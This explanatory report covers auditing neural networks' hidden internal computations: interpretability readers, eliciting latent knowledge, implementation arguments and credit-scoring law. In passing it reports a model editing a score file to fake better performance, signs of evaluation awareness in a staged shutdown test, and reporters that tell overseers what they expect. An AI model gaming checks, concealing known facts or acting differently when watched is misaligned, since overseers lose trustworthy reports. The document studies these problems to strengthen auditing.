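# Auditing internal computations of neural networks that never reach their outputs

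## What a network computes and what it says

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, and most of their results never appear in the output. Auditing those calculations means recovering intermediate results from the network's internal numbers, checking that the recovery is right, and comparing the results with the output that users saw. Most of the evidence comes from large language models. Much of it dates from 2026, and a good part comes from the companies that build the models, which limits how far others can check it.

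*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports a small experiment from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence. The researchers then examined the numbers inside the model when it had written as far as "crook", using a technique that lists the words those numbers make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Early in the processing, the list contained "arithmetic" and "math". Later it contained "nine", which is 3², and then "seven", the answer, along with "answer" and "equals". In the last stages, "edly", the rest of "crookedly", replaced these words.

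### From text to numbers and back

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly". For each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than the token's identity. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Layers can also use the vectors at earlier positions, which is how an instruction at the top of a prompt affects the processing of a word much further down.

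An activation is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position at each layer, according to *jspace-lenses*, a collection of files for studying open models. That makes about 131,000 numbers for every token, which nobody can read by eye. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that activations are not easy to decode. In this report, a reader is any method that turns activations into something a person can understand.

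After the last layer the model has to get back to words. It multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and so obtains one score for every token in its vocabulary:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_final))

Here h_final is the last-layer vector, norm rescales it, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next position. At "ook", then, the model only had to produce "edly". Gurnee and colleagues describe the mental arithmetic as invisible in the model's output distribution, so someone who had saved the word scores as well as the text would still have missed it.

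Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought consists of sampled tokens, which the model takes back in as input. It is useful because a fixed stack of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform per token. One pass is enough to compute 3² − 2, but for longer calculations the model can write down an intermediate value and continue from it. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, argues that this limit is why chain of thought helps so much with monitoring today, since the hardest tasks push models to write out their working. He doesn't expect that to last, because larger models can do more within a single pass.

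Across many trials of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues found that the target almost never appeared when the prompt didn't tell the model to think of it. It appeared in a substantial fraction of trials when the prompt did, more often in larger models. Their rule for the arithmetic trials was lenient, since the target only had to reach the top of the list at any layer and any position, but the same rule produced the near-zero baseline, so it doesn't explain the difference. The bigger concern is that Anthropic built both the model and the reader and also ran the test. Nanda and two junior colleagues repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a different developer's model, and had "moderate success" in getting it to hold a concept in mind on instruction. A separate test of multi-step arithmetic failed to replicate, which Nanda thinks could plausibly be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.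 The general effect is therefore probably not unique to Claude, but the evidence for silent arithmetic is weaker in other models.

### Where a result can end up

An internal result is a value, judgement or plan that a network has computed and holds in its activations. Emitted output is anything that leaves the system, including text, scores, tool calls and other actions. Only some internal results reach the emitted output, and an auditor's task differs considerably depending on whether they do.

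A result that the user sees is easy to check. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8".

Other results leave the network but never reach the user. A developer may keep the chain of thought on its servers and show the user a summary, or nothing. Word scores are usually lost too, because the software samples one token and discards the scores of the rest. A user who sees "8" can't tell whether the model gave it a probability of 0.95 or 0.5. Anyone with a log of these results and permission to read it can recover them without any science of neural networks.

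A network also computes results that it never outputs but that a reader can find inside it. "Nine" and "seven" are examples, and so is "spider" in the question about legs, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers, and when they replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively deeper layers, in the order in which they are calculated.

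Unstated judgements can also appear in the readout. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language companion to the paper, describes a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. This looks like evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model's good behaviour in a test depends on that recognition, it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Nanda finds the words fairly persuasive, but doubts that the evidence yet supports confident conclusions about detecting unspoken awareness.

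Not all the evidence comes from Anthropic's models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counts prompts on which Minerva-7B holds an answer internally but suppresses it. The count depends somewhat on the reader, the tool used to detect the internal answer. In the later-middle layers, the reader that Gurnee and colleagues introduced identified 25 such prompts, and an older, simpler one identified 21.

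The network never outputs the remaining results, and present methods can't read them. They are hard to demonstrate, and the best available evidence is behaviour that seems to need information that a readout method doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage set in lines of fixed width. It broke its lines at roughly the right column, which would be hard without some running measure of length, yet the readout contained no numbers. Overwriting any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model directly how long the line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the readout. This example shows only what one readout method misses, because earlier research had already found line length represented in activations.

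We don't know how much this reader misses. The part of an activation that it can express in words never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but variance doesn't measure how many results are missed. The other 90% might mostly keep track of grammar, or it might include judgements that an auditor would want to see. The reader can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, because it works one token at a time, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), puts the informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5.

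Which computations are readable also depends on the methods available at the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a reader that describes activations in sentences, and the one used in the 3² − 2 experiment followed in July.

### Why not simply ask the model?

If models reliably reported what they had worked out, an auditor could question them instead of examining their activations. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in December 2021 by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why training may not make models this reliable. The problem it describes, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train a model to report facts that it has worked out and its questioners cannot observe. "Knowledge" here can simply mean information that the network holds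 in a form its later calculations can use.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A sufficiently clever plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap or the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

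The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can grade its answers only in simple situations where they are sure what happened, and the hope is that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as the graders are right, the two give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, the error score that training reduces. But if a plan makes the camera show the diamond in place when it is gone, the translator answers that it is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the graders make mistakes during training,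 the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

More examples of the same sort won't distinguish them. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical camera views, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both.

None of this proves that training will produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues reason about worst cases, model both the predictor and the human as idealized probability networks, and say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) offers some hopeful evidence. It cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels corrected some but not all of the flaws, perhaps because the intended behaviour was simpler to learn. It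 also cites studies in which internal signals predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading, and concludes that the gap between what a network represents internally and what it outputs has been observed as well as theorized.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a theorem. In the paper, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer given what it observes. Suppose a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. A model that learns to judge the code and a model that learns to predict the engineer's verdict both score perfectly. If they are later given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer, only the first model will catch it. The theorem covers training that depends only on behaviour and does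 not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator is perfect in training but fallible anywhere else, such training may yield the agent that imitates the evaluator.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty but leaves open how often training goes wrong in practice. Still, an auditor who tests a finished model only on questions with known answers is in much the same position as the engineer. The theorem covers only behaviour, which is the reason to look at activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of feedback.

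Examining a network's internal computations can also fail to reveal what it leaves out of its output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer differently depending on which of two characters, Alice or Bob, appears in the prompt. Before running their experiments, they considered that a model might represent the truthful character's answer in every context, in which case an auditor could recover it even when the model gave a false answer. Alternatively, the model might represent that answer only when the truthful character was present, leaving nothing to recover in the other contexts.

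*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether a model believed statements placed in its prompt or had only learned to go along with them. Training had rewarded the model for not citing the tag that marked the statements, so its answers were poor evidence. The study instead counted words connected with falsity in the model's activations, and found no sign that the model took the statements to be false. The answers alone could not have shown this, but a tool that reads activations and misses line lengths could also miss disbelief.

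### The questions an audit has to answer

A readout is a list of words, and someone has to interpret it to work out what the network computed. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to silently count the characters in a 40-character line, the readout included "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The model may have had an exact count or only an estimate.

A network can contain a result without using it. When the prompt included a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Replacing it with "French" made the model name French as the language, and Victor Hugo where it had named García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The opening experiment also doesn't show whether the model used "nine" to get "seven", because the copied sentence would be the same either way. In other tests,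 replacing number words often failed to change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers somewhere the readout doesn't reach, or that the form it uses to compute with a number may not match the pattern for the word.

A report is what the system says about what it computed or how it reached its answer. Reports can match internal results, but they don't have to. When the researchers planted the pattern for "lightning" and asked the model what thought it detected, it named lightning, and it named the planted concept in most trials of this kind. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. An auditor would want to compare that reading with any explanation the model gave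 for the better score.

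## Deciding when an internal result counts as an output

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting, it apparently also calculated that 3² − 2 is seven, without writing anything about the calculation. Two people could agree on everything that happened inside the network and still disagree about whether "seven" was one of its outputs. This disagreement matters more when the internal result is a judgement about a loan applicant or a sign that the model's own answer is wrong. Statutes and court rulings settle the question for particular purposes, but an auditor needs a general rule for which internal results to record as the system's own.

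### Three positions

On the output-only view, an internal result counts as an output only if it reaches the emitted output. There are good reasons for this view. Emitted output is what affects people, everyone who receives it can check it, and it doesn't change when someone invents a new tool for reading internal states. Networks also compute many things they never act on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying unrelated text. The concept appeared in the internal readout more often than when the prompt didn't mention it as an instruction, but less often than when the prompt told the model to think about it. If every internal appearance counted as an output, auditors would blame the model for a concept that was there because someone had told it to ignore it.

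The problem with the output-only view is that it treats two systems as the same whenever their outputs match. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) describes one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. Someone checking whether hiring software works out applicants' ages before it rejects them is asking about this kind of difference.

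The decodability view, at the other extreme, counts as an output anything an auditor can decode from the activations. The best argument for it is that auditors can't know beforehand which results will matter. It also prevents a developer from dismissing an embarrassing result as an intermediate step, and it avoids a long argument about what it means for a network to use a result. Even a result the network doesn't use may be worth knowing about, since further training could change that.

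A compromise is to count an internal result only if it passes stated tests. This can include the age estimate and leave out things that the reader made up. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose the tests and that a result's status may change as they improve. The compromise is still preferable to the decodability view, which is much simpler but fails for a reason that philosophers found before language models existed.

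### An unrestricted decoder can find almost anything

If a network's activations are different for every prompt, a sufficiently powerful decoder can use them to identify the prompt and then do the calculation itself. Such a decoder will return "seven" for the 3² − 2 prompt whether or not the network did any arithmetic.

Hilary Putnam made a more radical version of this point about a rock, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers reconstructs the argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam chose one that alternates between two states, A and B, and considered an ordinary physical system from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s₁ to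 s₇, and define:

A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

Under these definitions, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton should. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. The rock does none of the computing, because whoever wrote the definitions already knew the sequence.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same formal structure as the program. He conceded that a tighter definition of computation, which included causal relations among program states, could probably block this result. But he thought computational states would still be "assigned to the physics" by an observer, which he considered a deeper problem.

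Chalmers replies that a system in state A would have to move to state B however it got to A, so passing through the right sequence once is not enough. The rock fails this requirement because slightly different surroundings could have pushed it into some other state. The requirement also covers transitions that never occur. If the automaton's rules take C to D, some state of the rock must correspond to C and lead to one that corresponds to D.

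Chalmers then found that even the stricter conditions were too easy to meet. A system meets them for every automaton without inputs if it has a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The conditions are harder to meet for automata with inputs, unless the system also keeps a record of everything it has received. With a dial and an input record, the machine that always outputs zero counts as an implementation of the prime tester, which Chalmers calls quite counterintuitive.

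Chalmers's solution was to require internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, the state is a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate physical region, and the system must behave correctly for every combination of their values. Fake implementations remain possible in principle, but they would be enormous. One with three components would have to store records that grew about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer in 100 steps.

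Bishop's 2002 rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion but rejects the reply's appeal to what a system would have done. Shagrir is more concerned that one system can implement several automata at once. These disputes are about whether running the right computation is enough to have a mind, and an auditor doesn't need to settle most of that. An auditor can test what a neural network would have done by changing an activation and running the network again. Shagrir's concern still applies, though, because two different accounts of the same activations might both fit.

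### The same problem in neural networks

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn the idea behind Chalmers's requirement into something that researchers can check on a network. Someone proposes an algorithm H as an account of what a network L computes. They supply a translation τ from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and a second translation ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. The account holds if

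τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i in a permitted set. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

One of their examples is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. One hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and zero otherwise. A second unit does the same for x₂ − x₁, so the two units are equal exactly when the first pair match. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the answers are "yes" and "no", which disagree. Overwriting the two units with their values from a run in which the first pair differed changes the first answer to "no". The two answers now agree, so the output changes, as it would in the algorithm.

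That seems to deal with the rock, and with a simple translation it does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it fails when the translation can be as complicated as anyone likes. Networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers first redescribe each layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and look for the algorithm's variables in the new description. According to the theorem, some alignment map will make a network fit any given algorithm perfectly, provided that:

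- the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task, so that it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The permitted changes are also limited to values that could arise from actual inputs.

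"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm for the task that the network already performs, so nobody can use the theorem to find a chess engine in a translation model. The theorem is still a problem for auditors, because they often have to establish which of several ways of reaching the same answer the network used.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that an untrained transformer almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding error. They admit that the assumption about reachable outputs may fail in theory, though language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

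Activations that differ for every input amount to a record of the input, which is what let the zero machine pass as a prime tester. Chalmers's remedy was to keep the components in separate regions, and he warned that arbitrary global mappings would destroy that structure. An unrestricted alignment map is such a mapping, applied to a whole layer. Auditors also cannot simply require separate neurons for separate results, because much research suggests that single neurons help represent several things.

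Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps, to see whether the problem arises outside the proof. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. The researchers tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, of which only the larger ones learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size when their weights were still random, even though these networks don't meet the theorem's last condition. A random network hasn't learned the task, so the fit must have come from the map.

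Flexible maps have limits in practice. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. In a separate task, one of the three algorithms they tried stayed at about 50% even with the nonlinear map, probably because the map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The researchers describe the construction in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

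### A limited reader, fixed in advance

The obvious response is to limit what the reader can do. A linear reader can only take weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, so it can do little to solve the problem itself. In the names task, linear maps behaved as an auditor would want, coming close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model and improving roughly as the model did.

Linear maps aren't a complete answer. They sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even they had partly learned the task. Networks may also store some results in forms that no linear map can recover. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the pattern as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They advise deciding case by case.

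How much the auditor can adjust after seeing the case also matters. The Jacobian lens, the reader behind the 3² − 2 result, leaves little room for this. Gurnee and colleagues computed a single matrix for each layer by averaging over a thousand prompts, then used the same matrices for every readout, so the matrices were not adjusted to find "seven" in the painting prompt. An auditor could still search dozens of layers, many token positions and a long list of words until something suitable appears, and should therefore decide beforehand where to look and what will count as a hit.

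Chalmers did not want to dismiss Putnam's definitions as unnatural, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states, and a theory of mind would need one. An auditor doesn't need an objective line, because even a somewhat arbitrary limit, if set in advance, prevents someone from choosing the definitions to fit the answer. The reader's performance on new inputs then shows whether the limit was a good one. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which mappings to allow.

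### Four tests

Researchers have no agreed standard for when an internal result counts. The following criterion is this reference's own synthesis:

1. Readable: a reader with limited power, fixed in advance, recovers the result.
2. Held: the network holds the result, and the reader did not supply it.
3. Used: changing the result changes the network's behaviour in the way that its content predicts.
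4. Reportable: the network can draw on the result when someone asks about it.

A result that is readable, held, used and reportable counts as an output of the network's internal computation, even if it never left the system. It must be at least readable and held to support any claim about what the network computed. Whether it is also used and reportable determines what an auditor can say about it.

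Readable needs to be separated from held because a reader's output may include claims that it did not find in the network. One such reader, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in sentences. One model writes the description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from it, and the score improves as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the example of a description with two parts. The first part is that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, someone could replace the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the new wording changed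 the rebuilt activation.

A good score can support the claim that a description picks out the right activation even when the interesting part of the description comes from the model that wrote it. That model is a full language model and can infer things that aren't in the activation. Šekrst and Geld want auditors to use separate fields for the part that picks out the activation and the interesting part. They also want auditors to check claims about what an activation does by changing the activation and observing the model, and they require that the check be able to prove the description wrong.

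A record that an internal result was used has to name the task it was used for. Claude used its internal "Spanish" to name the language of a passage, but not to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues also inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked whether the language changed partway through. The model still noticed the change when they had swapped its internal "Spanish" for "French". It therefore used the internal "Spanish" for only one of the three tasks, so neither "used" nor "unused" alone would be an accurate record.

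A model's ability to report a concept depends on a fairly small part of the activation. The same researchers took the patterns for various concepts and split each into a part that the Jacobian lens can express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked a model to think of something in a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the expressible part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Some advantage was expected, because the lens is built to find things the model is disposed to put into words, but the size of the gap still suggests that a network can hold a lot that it cannot report.

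A result may also become reportable only when someone asks. In one trial, the model had to predict the next word of a passage and correctly chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. When the model was instead asked what part of speech would come next, such words appeared at three positions. This complicates testing for reportability, because an auditor who asks about a result and gets the right answer may have prompted the model to work it out on the spot. The evidence is better if the auditor first changes the stored result and the model's answer changes with it.

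### When a result passes some tests and fails others

Many results will not pass all four tests. A lending system might compute a risk score in its activations, refuse an application because of it and output only the word "declined". Suppose an auditor can read the score, and lowering it turns the refusal into an approval, but the system cannot state the score when asked. The score belongs in the record as a reason for the decision, but it would go too far to claim that the system withheld it, because the system could not have reported it. The developer may still have to explain why it deployed a system that makes decisions for reasons the system can't state.

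Conversely, a network may hold a result that it could report but doesn't use for the task at hand, such as the name of the language when it continues a Spanish passage. An auditor can record that the information was present, but shouldn't offer it as an explanation of the text the network produced.

Networks use some results that the available reader can't read, like the measure of length that Claude relied on to break its lines. The auditor should then record that something influenced the behaviour and that the reader could not identify it. If a result is readable but fails the test of being held, there is nothing to record about the network, because the reading may be a confabulation, a fluent statement that the activations don't support.

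A result that has no effect on what the network does is harder to classify. One could argue that it isn't the network's conclusion in any useful sense. But a patient's diagnosis can be present in a network that hasn't used it yet, and a different prompt might make the network output it. It seems best to record such a result as information present in the network, and to avoid words like "concluded" or "decided".

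Experiments also usually cannot show that an internal result affects nothing. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts where the answer depended on it. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The model uses the country or month in some form to answer such prompts, so many of the failures were probably failures of the swap. An auditor who changes a result and sees no effect has learned only that this particular change did not affect the behaviour measured.

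### Discoverable and disclosed

None of the four tests covers whether anyone was told the result. A result is discoverable if someone with access to the model's weights and activations (white-box access) can recover it. It is disclosed if the system has put it into a form that its recipient could read at the time. The rejected loan applicant received one word. If an auditor extracts the risk score a year later, the score was discoverable all along, but the system never disclosed it to the applicant.

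Disclosure depends on the recipient and on timing. A chain of thought that stays on the developer's servers is disclosed to the developer but not to the user. An activation saved in spring 2026 may have become readable that July, when the Jacobian lens came out, but that was too late to help people who had used the model in the spring.

Tools that describe activations in sentences make it easy to confuse an internal result with an output. A second model writes a sentence such as "I am being tested" from one stored activation, but the sentence looks like a statement by the model under audit. Šekrst and Geld call this "a first-person presentation of a third-person interpretation". They compare it to a witness's description that is good enough to pick a suspect out of a line-up. The description might be very useful to the police, but it isn't a confession or evidence of what the suspect did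 that night.

In a borderline case, a company could build a reader into its product and show users the readout beside every answer. The readout would then be part of the output, and its contents would be disclosed. It could still be wrong, so it would need the same checks as any other reading.

### Finding fault and giving credit

Suppose a customer service model tells someone that their refund has gone through, while its activations hold the result that the payment failed. If that interpretation of the activations survives the tests, it counts against the model, because the model made a false statement while it had the correct information. If the result was also reportable, the model could have given it to the customer.

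The developer can't cite the same reading as evidence of candour on the grounds that the truth was available inside the network, because the customer couldn't look there. A correct result inside the network combined with a false statement outside it is what concealment would look like, so the reading weakens the case for candour. A reading can't replace a statement, but it can support one that the system actually made, for example by showing that a reported reason matches what the network used.

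If decodable results earned credit for candour and there were no restrictions on the decoder, the credit would be worthless. Almost every network would qualify, because someone could always build a decoder that found the required fact in its activations. Developers would then have no reason to make their systems disclose anything. Crediting a system because a reading shows nothing bad is a separate mistake. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who has heard that a reading tool reveals a model's true thoughts may treat a missing explanation as exoneration.

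A single word in a readout is still not enough evidence to accuse a system of wrongdoing. "Manipulation" might appear because the model plans to manipulate someone or because it has detected manipulation in the text it is processing. Even a well-supported reading can be ambiguous in this way. Anthropic's researchers found that a signal for evaluation awareness moved in the expected direction when they made test prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a signal for artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved the same way. They argue that the standard of evidence should rise with the harm that acting on a mistake would cause, and that auditors should record a claim about what an activation does only after it passes an intervention check.

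The table applies the tests to the opening experiment, the lending example and the Spanish passage. The lending example is hypothetical, and its entries assume that the auditor's checks came out as described above.

| | "Seven", from 3² − 2, while copying a sentence | Risk score behind a refused loan | "Spanish", while continuing a Spanish passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readable | Yes, with a lens fixed in advance | Yes | Yes, with the same lens |
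| Held | Probably; such targets almost never appear without the instruction | Yes, if the reader also works on new applicants and fails on a random network | Yes; swapping it changes the answer when the model has to name the language |
| Used | Not shown; the copied sentence is the same either way | Yes; lowering the score reverses the decision | Not for the continuation |
| Reportable | Likely, but a direct test would have to confirm it | No | Yes |
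| Disclosed | No | No; the applicant sees only "declined" | Not as a label, though the text is visibly Spanish |
| What to record | A result computed on instruction, with no known effect on the text | A reason for the decision, which the system could not have reported | Information present, but not an explanation of the text |

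## What the law already says about results that are computed but not announced

In the lending example, the applicant sees only "declined", and the risk score behind the refusal never leaves the network. Courts and regulators have already had to decide what people may learn about scores and inferences that companies keep to themselves. Nobody wrote the rules below for activations, so applying them to a network's internal results means arguing by analogy. Most are also privacy rules, which cover only information about people. They might cover a network's estimate of an applicant's age, but not its inference that it is being tested.

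### When a score is already a decision

The closest case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores, such as the probability that a person will repay a loan, by comparing people with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to list the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

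That last point mattered under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. If the score was only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA had no duties under the article.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The calculation was automatic, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because SCHUFA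 would not owe OQ an explanation and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. Scoring that plays this role is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

According to commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling therefore depends on evidence that people acted on the score. One of the four tests for counting an internal result similarly requires that the result be used.

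The analogy is also weaker because SCHUFA sent its score to a bank. If a lender's own network computes a score internally and outputs only "declined", the refusal is already an automated decision, made by a company that can examine the network. The gap in legal protection that worried the judges doesn't arise, so the ruling gives little reason to treat the score as a second decision.

It may matter more when a lender rents a model from another company and nearly always follows its recommendation. Only the other company can examine the activations. Under the Court's reasoning, producing the recommendation could itself be a decision, and that company would have to include the internal score in its explanation. The company might reply that it only processes data on the lender's instructions, a defence that SCHUFA didn't have.

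### What the person affected can ask to know

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company supplied nothing further, and the dispute over enforcement reached a court in Vienna.

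The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK was wrong. That information, which included a score, suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Auditors look for this kind of mismatch when they compare a system's report with its internal results, although here the misleading account came from a company.

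An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula and the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used their data as well as which data it used.

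Neither a printout of activations nor a list of the words that a reader found at each layer would meet this standard. A lender can follow the Court's suggestion without inspecting the network's internals, by changing the income on the application, running the model again and checking whether the answer changes. The judgment is therefore a weak basis for demanding that companies read activations.

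The explanation has to describe what the company actually did. If a network refused a loan because of its guess at the applicant's age but gave their income as the reason, a lender that only repeated that reason would not have explained the decision. The Court added that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. It did not have to consider a company that can't work out how its own system reached a result, which is common among those that deploy large neural networks.

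The two assessments conflicted, and the Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK the one that led to the refusal, she could obtain it through her right of access, which extends to personal data that a company generates itself. The company would also have to explain how it had arrived at that assessment. If it believed that the explanation contained trade secrets, it would have to give the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. The Court also held that the GDPR ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake.

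### Inferences that a business keeps to itself

The California Consumer Privacy Act comes closer to addressing unreported results. It lets people ask a business for the specific pieces of personal information the business has collected about them. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, written in response to a state legislator's question, Attorney General Bonta and his deputy Lee (2022) concluded that this includes conclusions the business has drawn internally, unless an exception applies.

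Their opinion sets two conditions. The inference must come from the kinds of information that the Act lists, a long list that includes purchases, location and online activity. The business must also use the inference to create a profile of the consumer, which Bonta and Lee take to mean predicting a salient characteristic. It doesn't matter whether the business generated the inference itself or bought it, because the Act covers information collected *about* a consumer, not only information collected *from* them. The legislator's letter had suggested instead that a business doesn't "collect" something it generates.

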